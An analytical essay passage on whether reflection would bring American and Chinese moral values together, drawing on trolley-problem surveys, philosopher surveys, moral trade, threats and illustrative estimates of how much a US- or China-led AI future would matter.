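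*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers to three trolley problems from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. In every country, support was highest in Switch, lower in Loop and lowest in Footbridge. American respondents were among the most willing to sacrifice someone, and Chinese respondents were among the least. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations.

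Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö surveyed random samples of about 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China. In the Switch case, 81% of American respondents and 52% of Chinese respondents approved of diverting the trolley. But the translations differed. Chinese respondents were asked whether this was morally permissible, while Americans were asked whether the person should do it. Two other studies found no significant difference between Chinese and American participants, though one of them tested Chinese immigrants in the United States, in English.

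If the figures of 81% and 52% are right, they correspond to a standardized difference of about 0.83, which is large compared with most gaps in values. Two random Americans would disagree about Switch 31% of the time, an American and a Chinese person 49%, and two Chinese people 50%. An American would therefore disagree with Chinese people more often than with other Americans, while a Chinese person would disagree with Americans about as often as with compatriots.

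Some evidence bears on whether careful thinkers in different cultures tend toward the same views. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. According to Knobe, people who do well on this test are more likely to accept sacrificing one person to save several, and more likely to deny that anyone could have free will in a deterministic universe. The correlation for free will also appears among Asian participants.

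Reflection could raise approval in Switch in both countries without bringing them closer together. If approval rose by ten percentage points in each, from 81% to 91% and from 52% to 62%, the gap would still be 29 points. Careful thinkers may also differ from other people in education or personality, so the correlation doesn't show that thinking harder changed anyone's view.

### People who reflect for a living

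Academic philosophers have spent years on moral questions and have read many of the same arguments, so if reflection quickly brought people to agree, one would expect to see agreement among them. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited (23%) completed. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some chose more than one answer or gave a different one.

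| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology (duties) 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
| Should you divert the trolley in Switch? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should you push the man in Footbridge? | Yes 22%, no 56% |
| Would you enter a machine that gives you any experiences you like? | Yes 13%, no 77% |

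The three theories of ethics have nearly equal support among people with similar training, which counts against rapid convergence. Specialists in normative ethics don't agree with each other more about eating meat, either. Among them, 49% think it is wrong, slightly closer to an even split than the 45% among all respondents.

But the survey probably exaggerates how much philosophers disagree about morality as a whole. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions familiar to philosophers, and those are usually the ones still in dispute, unlike whether it is wrong to torture children for fun. Philosophers also have more to gain professionally from defending an unpopular theory well than from announcing that a rival was right. On the experience machine, a clear majority share Yudkowsky's view that contact with reality matters. The 13% who would enter resemble Carlsmith's friends who see nothing wrong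 with it.

The survey can't show whether reflection would lead different cultures to agree, because it covered mainly English-language philosophy and included no questions drawn from non-Western traditions. Agreement among philosophers wouldn't prove much by itself either. Stich and Machery describe a study in which philosophers and professors in other fields gave very different answers about whether a person in a story had knowledge. The psychologists who ran it suggest that philosophical training may create an echo chamber. If so, people can reflect for decades and still end up agreeing on what their teachers believed.

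### The order in which philosophers see the cases

If reflection leads everyone to the same moral views, the order in which people encounter arguments shouldn't affect their final views. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether order affects professional philosophers' judgments by showing them and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. Participants who saw Footbridge before Switch, for example, were more likely to judge the two cases alike than participants who saw Switch first. The effect was about as large among philosophers as in the other groups.

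The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers often use such principles to decide further cases, so the order in which they happened to see the first ones could affect much of their later thinking.

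Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged more reflection in their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and was told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Participants also judged two programmes against a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die.

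Philosophers were as sensitive to the order and wording of the problems as everyone else, and the enforced delay didn't reduce this sensitivity. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or had held a stable opinion before the experiment. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that moral philosophers are subject to order effects.

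Fifteen seconds is short, but the experts had thought about these cases for years, so the result is harder to dismiss. It supports Carlsmith's worry that a person's conclusions might depend on the order in which they read books or meet people. But order effects wouldn't necessarily make populations drift apart, because they mostly cancel out in the average if individuals meet the arguments in random orders. They would separate A from B only if most people in A learned the arguments in one order and most people in B in another, which might happen if the two had different national school curricula.

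### Whether arguments change what people think and do

Moral arguments could also fail to matter because people ignore them. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields on eight matters, including vegetarianism, charity and answering students' emails. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some of these but didn't clearly behave better on any. Bourget and Chalmers cite a related result in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat as bad.

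In 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer reported a more encouraging result from an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned some students to read an article on the ethics of eating meat and discuss it for 50 minutes, and the rest to do the same for charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Among the 495 students whose campus restaurant receipts the researchers obtained, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

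So a single class can change both opinions and conduct, at least for a while, but this one left its students more divided than the control group. Two random students would disagree 41% of the time at the control group's 29% agreement, and 49% of the time at the class's 43%. If more classes raised agreement to 90%, students would disagree less often. If it stayed near 50%, because the argument convinced only students who already cared about animals, the division would last. The students also read an article defending only one side, and an equally good article in defence of meat might have moved them back.

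Running the same experiment in two countries would be more informative. Suppose 29% of Americans and 15% of Chinese people opposed factory-farmed meat beforehand, and 43% of both did afterwards. This would be evidence that the argument makes the two populations' views more similar. If the figures afterwards were 43% and 18%, the argument would have widened the gap by increasing opposition much more in the United States than in China.

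### Reflection with the help of AI

Many people who reflect on their values in the future will probably do so with AI systems. An experiment published in 2024 by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggests that this could reduce disagreement. In small groups, 5,734 British participants wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. An AI system drafted a statement intended to win the whole group's support, and revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

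Convergence and compromise would both produce this result. People may support a statement because it is fair to everyone involved, even if their own ideals still differ greatly. Such statements could help A and B live together, but we couldn't infer from them what either would do with a galaxy of its own.

An AI adviser can also change people's moral judgments without giving them better reasons. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on the trolley problem. The chatbot had sometimes argued for sacrificing one person and sometimes against it. Participants tended to agree with whichever advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence.

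This kind of influence could make A and B agree if everyone consulted the same adviser, or make them disagree more if each population used advisers trained to respect its own traditions, as in the toy model where each population wanders as a group. In either case, we would not learn what people would conclude without the adviser's influence. Today's systems may well be more persuasive than the ones in these experiments.

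### Agreement that comes from fitting in

People influence each other's moral judgments too. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five in countries where it is easy to leave old friends and make new ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 in the Switch dilemma. They suggest that people distrust anyone who would make this sacrifice, and that being distrusted does more harm where friends are hard to replace. Part of the gap between Americans and Chinese might then come from social pressure, and private reflection could shrink it. But Awad and colleagues add that such pressure may make some ideas morally "unthinkable", in which case the pressure would affect private reflection too.

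Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act in the Switch and Footbridge dilemmas, and how many people out of 100 would find acting acceptable. Both groups rated their own likelihood of acting lower than the share of people they expected to approve, and the gap was larger among the Chinese participants. Jiang and Harvey conclude that the Chinese participants cared more about what others would think. This is possible, but someone who copied other people's opinions would show no gap between the two answers.

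Their paper also describes experiments in which people readily conformed to a majority that refused to sacrifice anyone, but less readily to one that favoured sacrifice. A discussion between Americans and Chinese might therefore end in agreement on whichever view makes a person look more trustworthy. To detect real convergence, researchers would have to check whether the participants still agree in private.

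### A more direct test

Suppose researchers recruited representative samples of Americans and Chinese and measured how they weigh personal liberty against social harmony. The questions would include unfamiliar cases, such as the society whose founders designed its children never to want to disagree. The researchers would then assign people at random to one of five conditions:

- **No reflection:** they only answer the questions again later.
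- **Facts:** they learn the best available evidence, such as how often censorship prevents violence.
- **Private reflection:** they get the same facts and spend several months on the strongest arguments from thinkers in both countries, in random order.
- **National discussion:** they get the same material and discuss it with compatriots.
- **Mixed discussion:** they discuss it with people from both countries, through translators.

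Everyone would answer again in private a year after the programme ended. Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result a year later | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The gap shrinks with facts alone | Much of the disagreement was about facts |
| The gap shrinks further with private reflection, whatever the order of the arguments | The two populations are converging |
| The gap shrinks only with mixed discussion | People are compromising or conforming |
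| Both averages move equally and the gap stays the same | Reflection changes values without bringing the populations together |
| The gap grows with national discussion | Each population drifts as a group |

The researchers would need to report the gap between the countries in the original units as well as the standardized difference, because the standardized difference would shrink even if the gap stayed the same and reflection made people within each country disagree more. They should also report how many people in each country would give up liberty or harmony entirely.

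Such a study is feasible. It would need about 500 people per country in each condition, or 5,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the gap from 0.5 to 0.25 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.4, it would need about 3,100 per country in each condition.

A study of this size could miss a weak pull towards agreement. In the toy model of reflection, each step closed 1% of the distance to a shared view. After 10 steps, a gap of 0.5 would have shrunk only to 0.45, which the study would probably not detect. After 500 steps, the gap would be less than 0.01. A positive result would be good evidence about the first few months of reflection and somewhat weaker evidence about the first few decades. It would be only very weak evidence about reflection over thousands of years, because people's options and even their minds could change so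 much in that time.

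## How minorities and bargains within a population affect the outcome

In the survey on animal welfare, few people in either population would answer above 9. The average answer is 6 in population A and 5 in population B, with a standard deviation of 2 in each. If the answers follow bell curves, 6.7% of A and 2.3% of B are above 9. The two populations' answers overlap by 80%, but A has nearly three times as many people with very strong views. The average is the wrong statistic for comparing A and B if these people will have influence far greater than their share of the population, or no influence at all.

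### How the gap grows among people with extreme views

| Standard deviations above B's average | Share of B | Share of A | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 |

The ratio keeps rising even though d stays at 0.5. A small difference in spread has a similar effect. If a third population had B's average but answers 20% more spread out, 0.62% of its members would be beyond three of B's standard deviations, the same share as in A.

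Nobody knows whether real values follow a bell curve this far from the average. A survey of 1,000 people in each population would find about one person in B and six in A beyond the three-standard-deviation mark, too few to check the curve's shape there. A scale that stops at 10 also can't separate people who care a great deal about animals from people who would sacrifice everything else for them.

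### How much power a minority gets

Suppose A and B each have a billion people, and everyone above 9, but nobody else, wants to redesign nature so that no wild animal ever suffers. The outcome depends on how each population makes decisions.

| How the population decides | B (2.3% want it) | A (6.7% want it) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | It doesn't happen | It doesn't happen |
| Everyone controls an equal share of resources | It happens in 2.3% of the universe | It happens in 6.7% of the universe |
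| One person can do it everywhere, and each supporter has a 1 in 100 million chance of succeeding | 20% chance that it happens | 49% chance that it happens |
| The same, but each supporter has a 1 in 10 million chance | 90% chance | 99.9% chance |

Majority voting removes the difference between the populations, while equal shares preserve it. If anyone can act alone, the difference is greatest when success is difficult but not too difficult. If success is easy, somebody in each population will succeed, so the difference shrinks.

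Majorities can also block things that a minority values highly. MacAskill notes in Forethought's summary of the essay on convergence that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might consider the best goods anyone can buy. A future majority could ban the most valuable experiences in the same way. Requiring a large majority for any decision would make it harder to pass terrible laws, but it would also let small groups veto excellent ones.

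A small, united group can also decide the result under majority rule if the rest of the population is split between two large parties and the gap between them is smaller than the group. In A, the people above 9 could do this if the gap were less than 6.7 percentage points, and in B if it were less than 2.3.

If only a few people rule, the outcome depends heavily on whether any of them belong to the minority. Ten rulers chosen at random would include at least one person above 9 about 21% of the time in B and 50% of the time in A. With 100 rulers, the chances would be 90% in B and 99.9% in A.

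However, rulers don't come to power at random. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) is an essay about people who are certain of their ideology, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. It argues that they are more willing than others to seize power by force and may be better at it, and that most of those who came to power used violent coups or revolutions. Their numbers can also change quickly. In Germany, the Nazis and Communists together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933, so a survey taken in 1928 would have been a poor guide to who would soon be in control.

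### A survey on eternal punishment

The same essay reports a survey about people who want wrongdoers to suffer forever, a minority that most evaluators would fear. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and didn't badly contradict themselves. For example, they excluded anyone who said that the share of humanity deserving an extremely happy life and the share deserving endless unbearable pain were percentages that added up to more than 110%.

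To count as a supporter of eternal extreme punishment, a person had to meet three conditions:

1. They agreed (5 or more on a 7-point scale) that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
2. When asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, they chose "Forever". The other options started at "Not at all" and went up to millions of years.
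3. They said that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researchers also replaced the statement about hell with two others. When the statement was that the world should have a system for making deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, the rates were 8–11% in the first three countries and 19–24% in the others. When it was that the respondent would create such a system if they could, the rates were 7–11% and 16–23%. Religion alone doesn't explain the pattern, since most people in both China and the UK are atheists or agnostics.

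A quarter of the respondents thought that at least 7% of humanity, more than 500 million people today, deserved the punishment. Support for creating hell correlated modestly with a measure of sadism (0.25) and with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37), such as believing that some sources of knowledge are always correct and should never be doubted.

Before the researchers filtered the data, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. After filtering, the corresponding figure was 10%. One reader took this drop as a sign that Chinese respondents had answered less carefully than British and American ones, and that even their filtered answers might be noisier. The researchers replied that people who clicked at random would rarely meet all three conditions, and that the share who met them was about the same without the filters.

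The researchers seem right about random clicking. "Forever" was one of 11 options, so someone who chose every answer at random would meet all three conditions only about 4% of the time. But careless answers can also be consistent. The researchers themselves suggest that people who read very quickly might have treated each question as asking whether they were for or against evil people. Such people would give harsh answers every time, so a consistency test wouldn't detect them.

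The data from Pakistan are the weakest because only 13% of respondents there passed the filters. Among those who did, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Applying stricter filters to all six countries left 748 people and gave similar but somewhat less punitive results.

Comparisons between countries have further problems. The researchers recruited many of their British and American respondents through one online service and the Chinese, Turkish, Pakistani and Saudi respondents through another. The choice of service can matter a lot, since 39% of the Americans from the first were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of a group of Americans from the second. The samples also averaged only 180 people per country after filtering, so each rate has a margin of error of roughly five or six percentage points.

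If the rates are about right, they don't require a large difference between averages. Suppose people's desire for punishment follows a bell curve with the same spread in every country. Then rates of 12% in one country and 22% in another would mean that their averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart, which is ordinary for a question about values.

A minority could still do serious harm if everyone controlled an equal share of the universe. If 12% of one population and 22% of another spent 1% of their resources on eternal punishment, this would take up 0.12% and 0.22% of each population's resources. For an evaluator who thinks one galaxy of torture cancels out 100 galaxies of happy lives, the two futures lose about 12% and 22% of the best attainable value. If one galaxy of torture cancels out 1,000 happy ones, both futures are worse than extinction. An effective ban on torture would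 prevent this loss in either population, so to such an evaluator, having the ban matters more than which population is in charge.

Many respondents might not act on their answers, since agreeing with a strange hypothetical in an online survey is very different from building a torture chamber. The researchers reply that very capable AI could narrow this difference, because someone might only have to tell the AI what they want.

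### Trading across moral views

Minorities can also gain influence by making deals. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares greatly about animals and somewhat about poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

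People can trade even when they have opposite views on an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since their gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support.

Ord gives each possible arrangement two scores, one for each party's moral view. A voluntary trade has to score at least as well as the default (what would happen without a deal) for both parties, and better for at least one. Suppose two people would each score 5 by working on separate projects. Working together on either project would score 10 for the person whose project it is and 4 for the other, so neither wants to join the other's. But if they agree to toss a coin and work together on the winner's project, each can expect a score of 7. One of them could also join the other's project in return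 for a donation to a charity chosen by the person who joins.

The outcome of a bargain depends as much on what happens without one as on the parties' values. A minority that owns resources can offer them in trade, but if a majority decides how to use everything, the minority may have only its votes to trade. For example, a senator who holds the balance of power might support several government bills in return for one policy.

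### What a small minority could gain

Forethought considers trade the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of possible futures is mostly great. Even if most people never adopt the best moral view, a minority that does could get much of what it wants by trading with people who care about other things. In MacAskill's example, environmentalists mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems and total utilitarians want to spread joy as widely as possible. If the environmentalists control the Earth and the utilitarians settle distant galaxies, both can get most of what they want.

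Suppose a population is 95% environmentalists and 5% utilitarians, and everyone starts with an equal share of Earth and of every reachable galaxy. The environmentalists give 99 points out of 100 to nature on Earth and 1 point to keeping the galaxies wild. The utilitarians want as many galaxies as possible and care little about Earth. Without trade, the environmentalists score 95 out of 100 and the utilitarians score 5.

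Now the utilitarians offer their 5% of the Earth in exchange for all the environmentalists' galaxies. The environmentalists gain 4.95 points on Earth and lose 0.95 in space, so they score 99. The utilitarians score almost 100.

Such a good result depends on how little the environmentalists care about space:

| Points environmentalists give to the Earth | Most galaxies the utilitarians can end up with |
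|---|---|
| 99 | 100% |
| 90 | 50% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 0 | 5% (no trade) |

When the environmentalists give the Earth 99 points, the size of the utilitarian minority hardly matters. Even if only 2% of the population were utilitarians, they would own enough of the Earth to buy every galaxy. But a population with no utilitarians would leave all the galaxies wild. By utilitarian standards, trade therefore removes the difference between a population with 2% utilitarians and one with 5%, and makes the difference between 2% and none about fifty times as large as it would be without trade.

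Forethought's argument allows for minorities as small as one person in a million, but in this example a minority of that size could buy only about 0.01% of the galaxies.

### When trade fails

Other people may want the same galaxies as the utilitarians. Suppose 45% of the population collected galaxies for their own sake, and only half were environmentalists. The collectors would bid for the environmentalists' galaxies too. If both groups of buyers paid the same price, the utilitarians would end up with about 10% of all galaxies instead of nearly all.

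Forethought expects more people to have such unlimited wants as they grow richer. It roughly guesses that a morally motivated minority's share of the people with unlimited wants would be about ten times its share of the whole population, so a group that made up 1% of everyone would get perhaps a tenth of the galaxies. Forethought adds that the timing of a deal matters, because people who could be satisfied with a few ordinary goods today might demand much more once they had them.

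Groups that want the same resources can gain if they find a way to use them that suits both. Forethought imagines one group that values only bliss and another that values mainly wisdom. If each controls half the resources and they don't cooperate, each gets 50% of what it wants. If they fill the universe with beings who are both blissful and wise, and each group thinks this is 80% as good as its own ideal, each gets 80%. If each thinks it is only 40% as good, both do better by dividing the universe.

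Similar values don't guarantee a good bargain. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship will satisfy both Annie and Bob. Two populations with nearly identical survey answers could face the same problem.

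Trade also requires trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up without the deal. Ord calls these factual trust and counterfactual trust. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break and to make negotiating much easier. Such contracts would help with factual trust, but they can't show what Paul would have done without the deal. Moral trade is rare today. A website built to cancel out opposing donations in the 2012 US election closed before it had arranged any trades.

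Some people refuse on principle to trade. The essay on fanaticism points out that no arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, because the Nazis wanted the Jews not to exist. Fanatics may also see any compromise as a betrayal of something sacred. By contrast, a cruel person with no ideology might give up cruelty in exchange for something they wanted more. The survey didn't include a question about whether supporters of eternal punishment would accept such a trade, which would be useful to know.

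A trade can also harm those who aren't part of it. Ord thinks such harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part, but animals and digital minds can't take part.

### Threats

Ord observes that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. He expects this problem to be limited, because people would stop making such offers if the offers made things worse. Threats are harder to avoid, because someone can make a threat without waiting for an offer.

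In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob gives in, he has less to spend on what he values. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

Threats could easily cancel the gains from trade. Suppose that, by a minority's standards, bargaining raises the value of the future from 5% to 90% of the best attainable, and a galaxy used to carry out a threat is as bad as 100 ideal galaxies are good. If threats took up 0.1% of all resources, the value would fall to about 80%. At 0.85%, the minority would do no better than without bargaining, and at 1% it would consider the future worse than extinction.

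People with good values may be especially vulnerable to threats because they are less willing to make them. They could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. According to the essay on fanaticism, fanatics have an advantage in making threats because others believe their threats but not their promises. Unbreakable contracts would make promises more reliable but could also make threats more believable. MacAskill adds that some groups might change their own values, or bind themselves in advance, to threaten others more effectively.

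Forethought concludes that if people could prevent such threats, trade would make a mostly-great future likely on every kind of moral view it considers except those on which value grows in proportion to resources. If even a small but meaningful share of resources goes into carrying out threats, most views give little reason for optimism. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires large sacrifices, but it doubts that every group would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that the system would last.

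### Equal averages, different futures

Imagine two populations with the same average concern for strangers. Everyone in the uniform population is an environmentalist who gives the Earth 99 points out of 100. The mixed population is 90% such environmentalists, 5% total utilitarians and 5% people who want to punish wrongdoers forever. The averages match because the utilitarians' high answers offset the punishers' low ones.

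The table scores their futures by a total utilitarian's standards. The best attainable future scores 100, and each galaxy of torture cancels out 100 happy galaxies. Everyone starts with an equal share of resources except under majority rule, and punishers spend 1% of their resources on torture if they are free to.

| How the population decides | Uniform population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
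| Majority rule | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares without trade | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares with trade and a ban on torture | 0 | 95 |
| Equal shares with trade but no ban, where carried-out threats use 1% of all resources | 0 | −10 |

Under equal shares without trade, the utilitarians create 5 points of value and the punishers destroy 5. Trade lets the utilitarians buy every galaxy the environmentalists own, which gives them 95% of all galaxies. Without the ban, the punishers' own torture destroys 5 points and carried-out threats destroy another 100, which makes the future worse than extinction.

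Bargaining can also make two populations' futures closer in value. If even 2% of the uniform population were utilitarians, they could trade for all the environmentalists' galaxies too, and that population's future would be slightly better than the mixed population's best future. A survey of a few hundred people might easily miss a group that small, or mistake a few careless answers for evidence of one.

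## An estimate for Americans and Chinese

If the United States or China became so much stronger than every other country that its values shaped the long-run future, how much would it matter to an American or a Chinese person which of the two it was? People mostly discuss this question in connection with AI, because the country with the most capable systems might gain a lasting advantage over the rest. The AI company Anthropic argues that the US and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. In the forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a citizen of neither country asks why so many people take it as an axiom that an American-led future would be better.

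### What people have argued about each future

In an essay on a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, OscarD concludes that such a future would be worse, but tentatively expects average welfare to be fairly high. Rulers whom nobody could overthrow might have less reason to censor people, although secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control. Superintelligent planners might also avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to a huge famine around 1960.

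OscarD expects the main loss to come from slower moral progress. The essay suggests, without measuring it, that most of the growth in concern for women, minorities and animals began in the West. It also argues that a society with many competing views is more likely to discover which futures are best. This conclusion depends partly on the evaluator's own moral views, because OscarD is fairly utilitarian and favours moral theories that are more common in the West.

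OscarD's comparison with Taiwan suggested that government explains more of the difference than culture does. If so, the difference may also be less permanent. A change of government could remove it, unless new technology made such a change impossible.

One reader replied that the belief that some people deserve eternal divine punishment is more common in the West, though the survey on eternal punishment found more support for it in China. The reader also worried that Western groups might use AI to found isolated societies or space colonies under their own rules. They leaned slightly towards a Chinese-led future over a Western-led one, but thought both were extremely risky.

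In the replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one person objects that values vary more within countries than between them. Another answers that individual differences cancel out in large groups, so 100 random Americans writing a constitution for an AI would predictably give more weight to political self-determination, and less to political unity, than 100 random Chinese people. The arithmetic supports this. If the two populations' averages differ by half a standard deviation, a random member of the higher-scoring population has a 64% chance of scoring higher than a random member of the other, but the average of 100 random members has a 99.98% chance of being higher than the other group's average. A third person points out that no real bureaucracy is a random sample of its country. Leaders' values may also differ from their citizens' in both countries, so an estimate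 based on citizens could be wrong about what either state would do.

Hardly anyone has put a number on the difference. One forum writer did, in a simulation of a race between the two countries to build transformative AI. Extinction scores 0, and a future in which an international consortium builds the AI without time pressure scores 1 on average. If the AI causes no catastrophe, an American-led future after a race averages 0.95 and a Chinese-led one 0.8. The writer chose these figures by judgment, and made the gap so small partly because daily life in China doesn't seem bad for most people, nearly any government would probably make poor use of the universe, and a visitor to Europe today might not notice a difference if Carthage had beaten Rome.

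The writer was less certain about the Chinese-led future and gave it a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the American-led one. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the Chinese-led future has about a 39% chance of being better than the American-led one, and about a 5% chance of being worse than extinction. The gap of 0.15 is measured as a fraction of the value of the consortium's future. If that future were worth 10% of the best feasible one, the gap would be 1.5 percentage points on Forethought's scale.

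### Three cases

A simple estimate needs four inputs: the value an evaluator loses if the other population leads, the value they lose if their own leads, the chance that the difference persists, and the chance that reflection doesn't remove it. Then

expected difference = (loss if the other leads − loss if one's own leads) × chance of persistence × chance of non-convergence

The estimate includes the probabilities because the choice of leader makes almost no difference to the long run if its effects fade early or if both populations end up with the same values. Suppose the effects have a 50% chance of persisting and the populations' values have a 70% chance of not converging, which multiply to 35%. These figures and the losses in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

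| Case | Loss if the other population leads | Loss if one's own leads | Expected difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust values | 4% | 3% | 0.35 |
| Intermediate | 60% | 30% | 10.5 |
| Extreme fragility | 99% | 98% | 0.35 |

Both populations would produce nearly everything the evaluator wants if values are robust, and would miss nearly all of it if values are extremely fragile. Nationality can make a large absolute difference only between these extremes, where the evaluator's own population would probably have values close enough to the evaluator's to produce a good future and the other population probably wouldn't.

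The difference is one percentage point in both cases, but its relative size varies greatly. With robust values, one's own population keeps 97% of the attainable value instead of 96%. With extreme fragility, it keeps 2% instead of 1%, which is twice as much.

This affects how much risk an evaluator should accept to have their own population lead. Suppose the evaluator wants to maximise expected value, and that if the difference in values fades or reflection removes it, the future will be as good as the one their own population would build. The highest extra extinction risk worth accepting is then the expected loss in value from the other population leading, divided by the value of the future their own population would build. This is about 0.4% with robust values, 15% in the intermediate case and 17.5% with extreme fragility. So someone with extremely fragile values could justify a very dangerous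 race to gain a third of a percentage point, because extinction would destroy very little by their standards.

### Why the middle case is probably too high

For Americans and Chinese, a difference of 30 percentage points between the losses is hard to reconcile with the survey evidence. The table uses the earlier threshold case, in which a future is either perfectly good or worthless depending on how close the ruling view is to the evaluator's, with whichever threshold makes nationality matter most. A gap of 0.5 standard deviations is realistic for a broad value, and 0.83 is the larger gap in one survey's answers to the Switch version of the trolley problem.

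| Gap between the populations | Whose view rules | Largest difference between the losses | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A random citizen's | 3 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 | The population's average | 6 points | 2 points |
| 0.83 | A random citizen's | 8 points | 3 points |
| 0.83 | The population's average | 15 points | 5 points |

The gap would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations to produce losses of 30% and 60% if average views prevailed, or 1.8 if a random citizen's views did. Institutions might amplify a gap that much, and populations might differ more about strange futures than about anything in a survey. But without an explanation like these, an estimate of 1 to 5 points is easier to defend than one of 10.

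The intermediate case also assumes that one's own population would achieve 70% of the best feasible value, but MacAskill expects only 5–10% on average if humanity survives. If one's own population would achieve 10% and the other 5%, the expected difference would be 1.75 points.

The estimate would be negative for many people. When two populations' average views on a question are half a standard deviation apart, 40% of each population have views closer to the other's average than to their own. An American in this group would lose less on that question if the average Chinese view prevailed than if the average American view did. The estimate describes a typical member of each population, so people who know their own views can make a better estimate from those views than from their nationality.

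### Whether the difference would last

History gives little support for a 50% chance that the difference would persist. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2019) describes the worry that people have less influence over outcomes further in the future. For example, you might greatly change the chance that the world has just institutions in 100 years without noticeably changing the chance that it has them in a million years. Tarsney notes that experts often predict politics badly even a few years ahead, and that it is hard to find anyone who correctly foresaw the effects of their choices centuries later.

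In the published version of the paper, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023), this fading comes from random events that each wipe out the effect of earlier choices. One such event might be a new religion that would have spread everywhere whether America or China led the world. If these events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

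| Average time between such events | Chance the difference lasts 1,000 years | Chance it lasts a million years | Average over the first million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 37% | practically 0% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 years | 99% | 0.005% | 10% |
| 1 million years | 99.9% | 37% | 63% |
| 10 million years | 99.99% | 90% | 95% |

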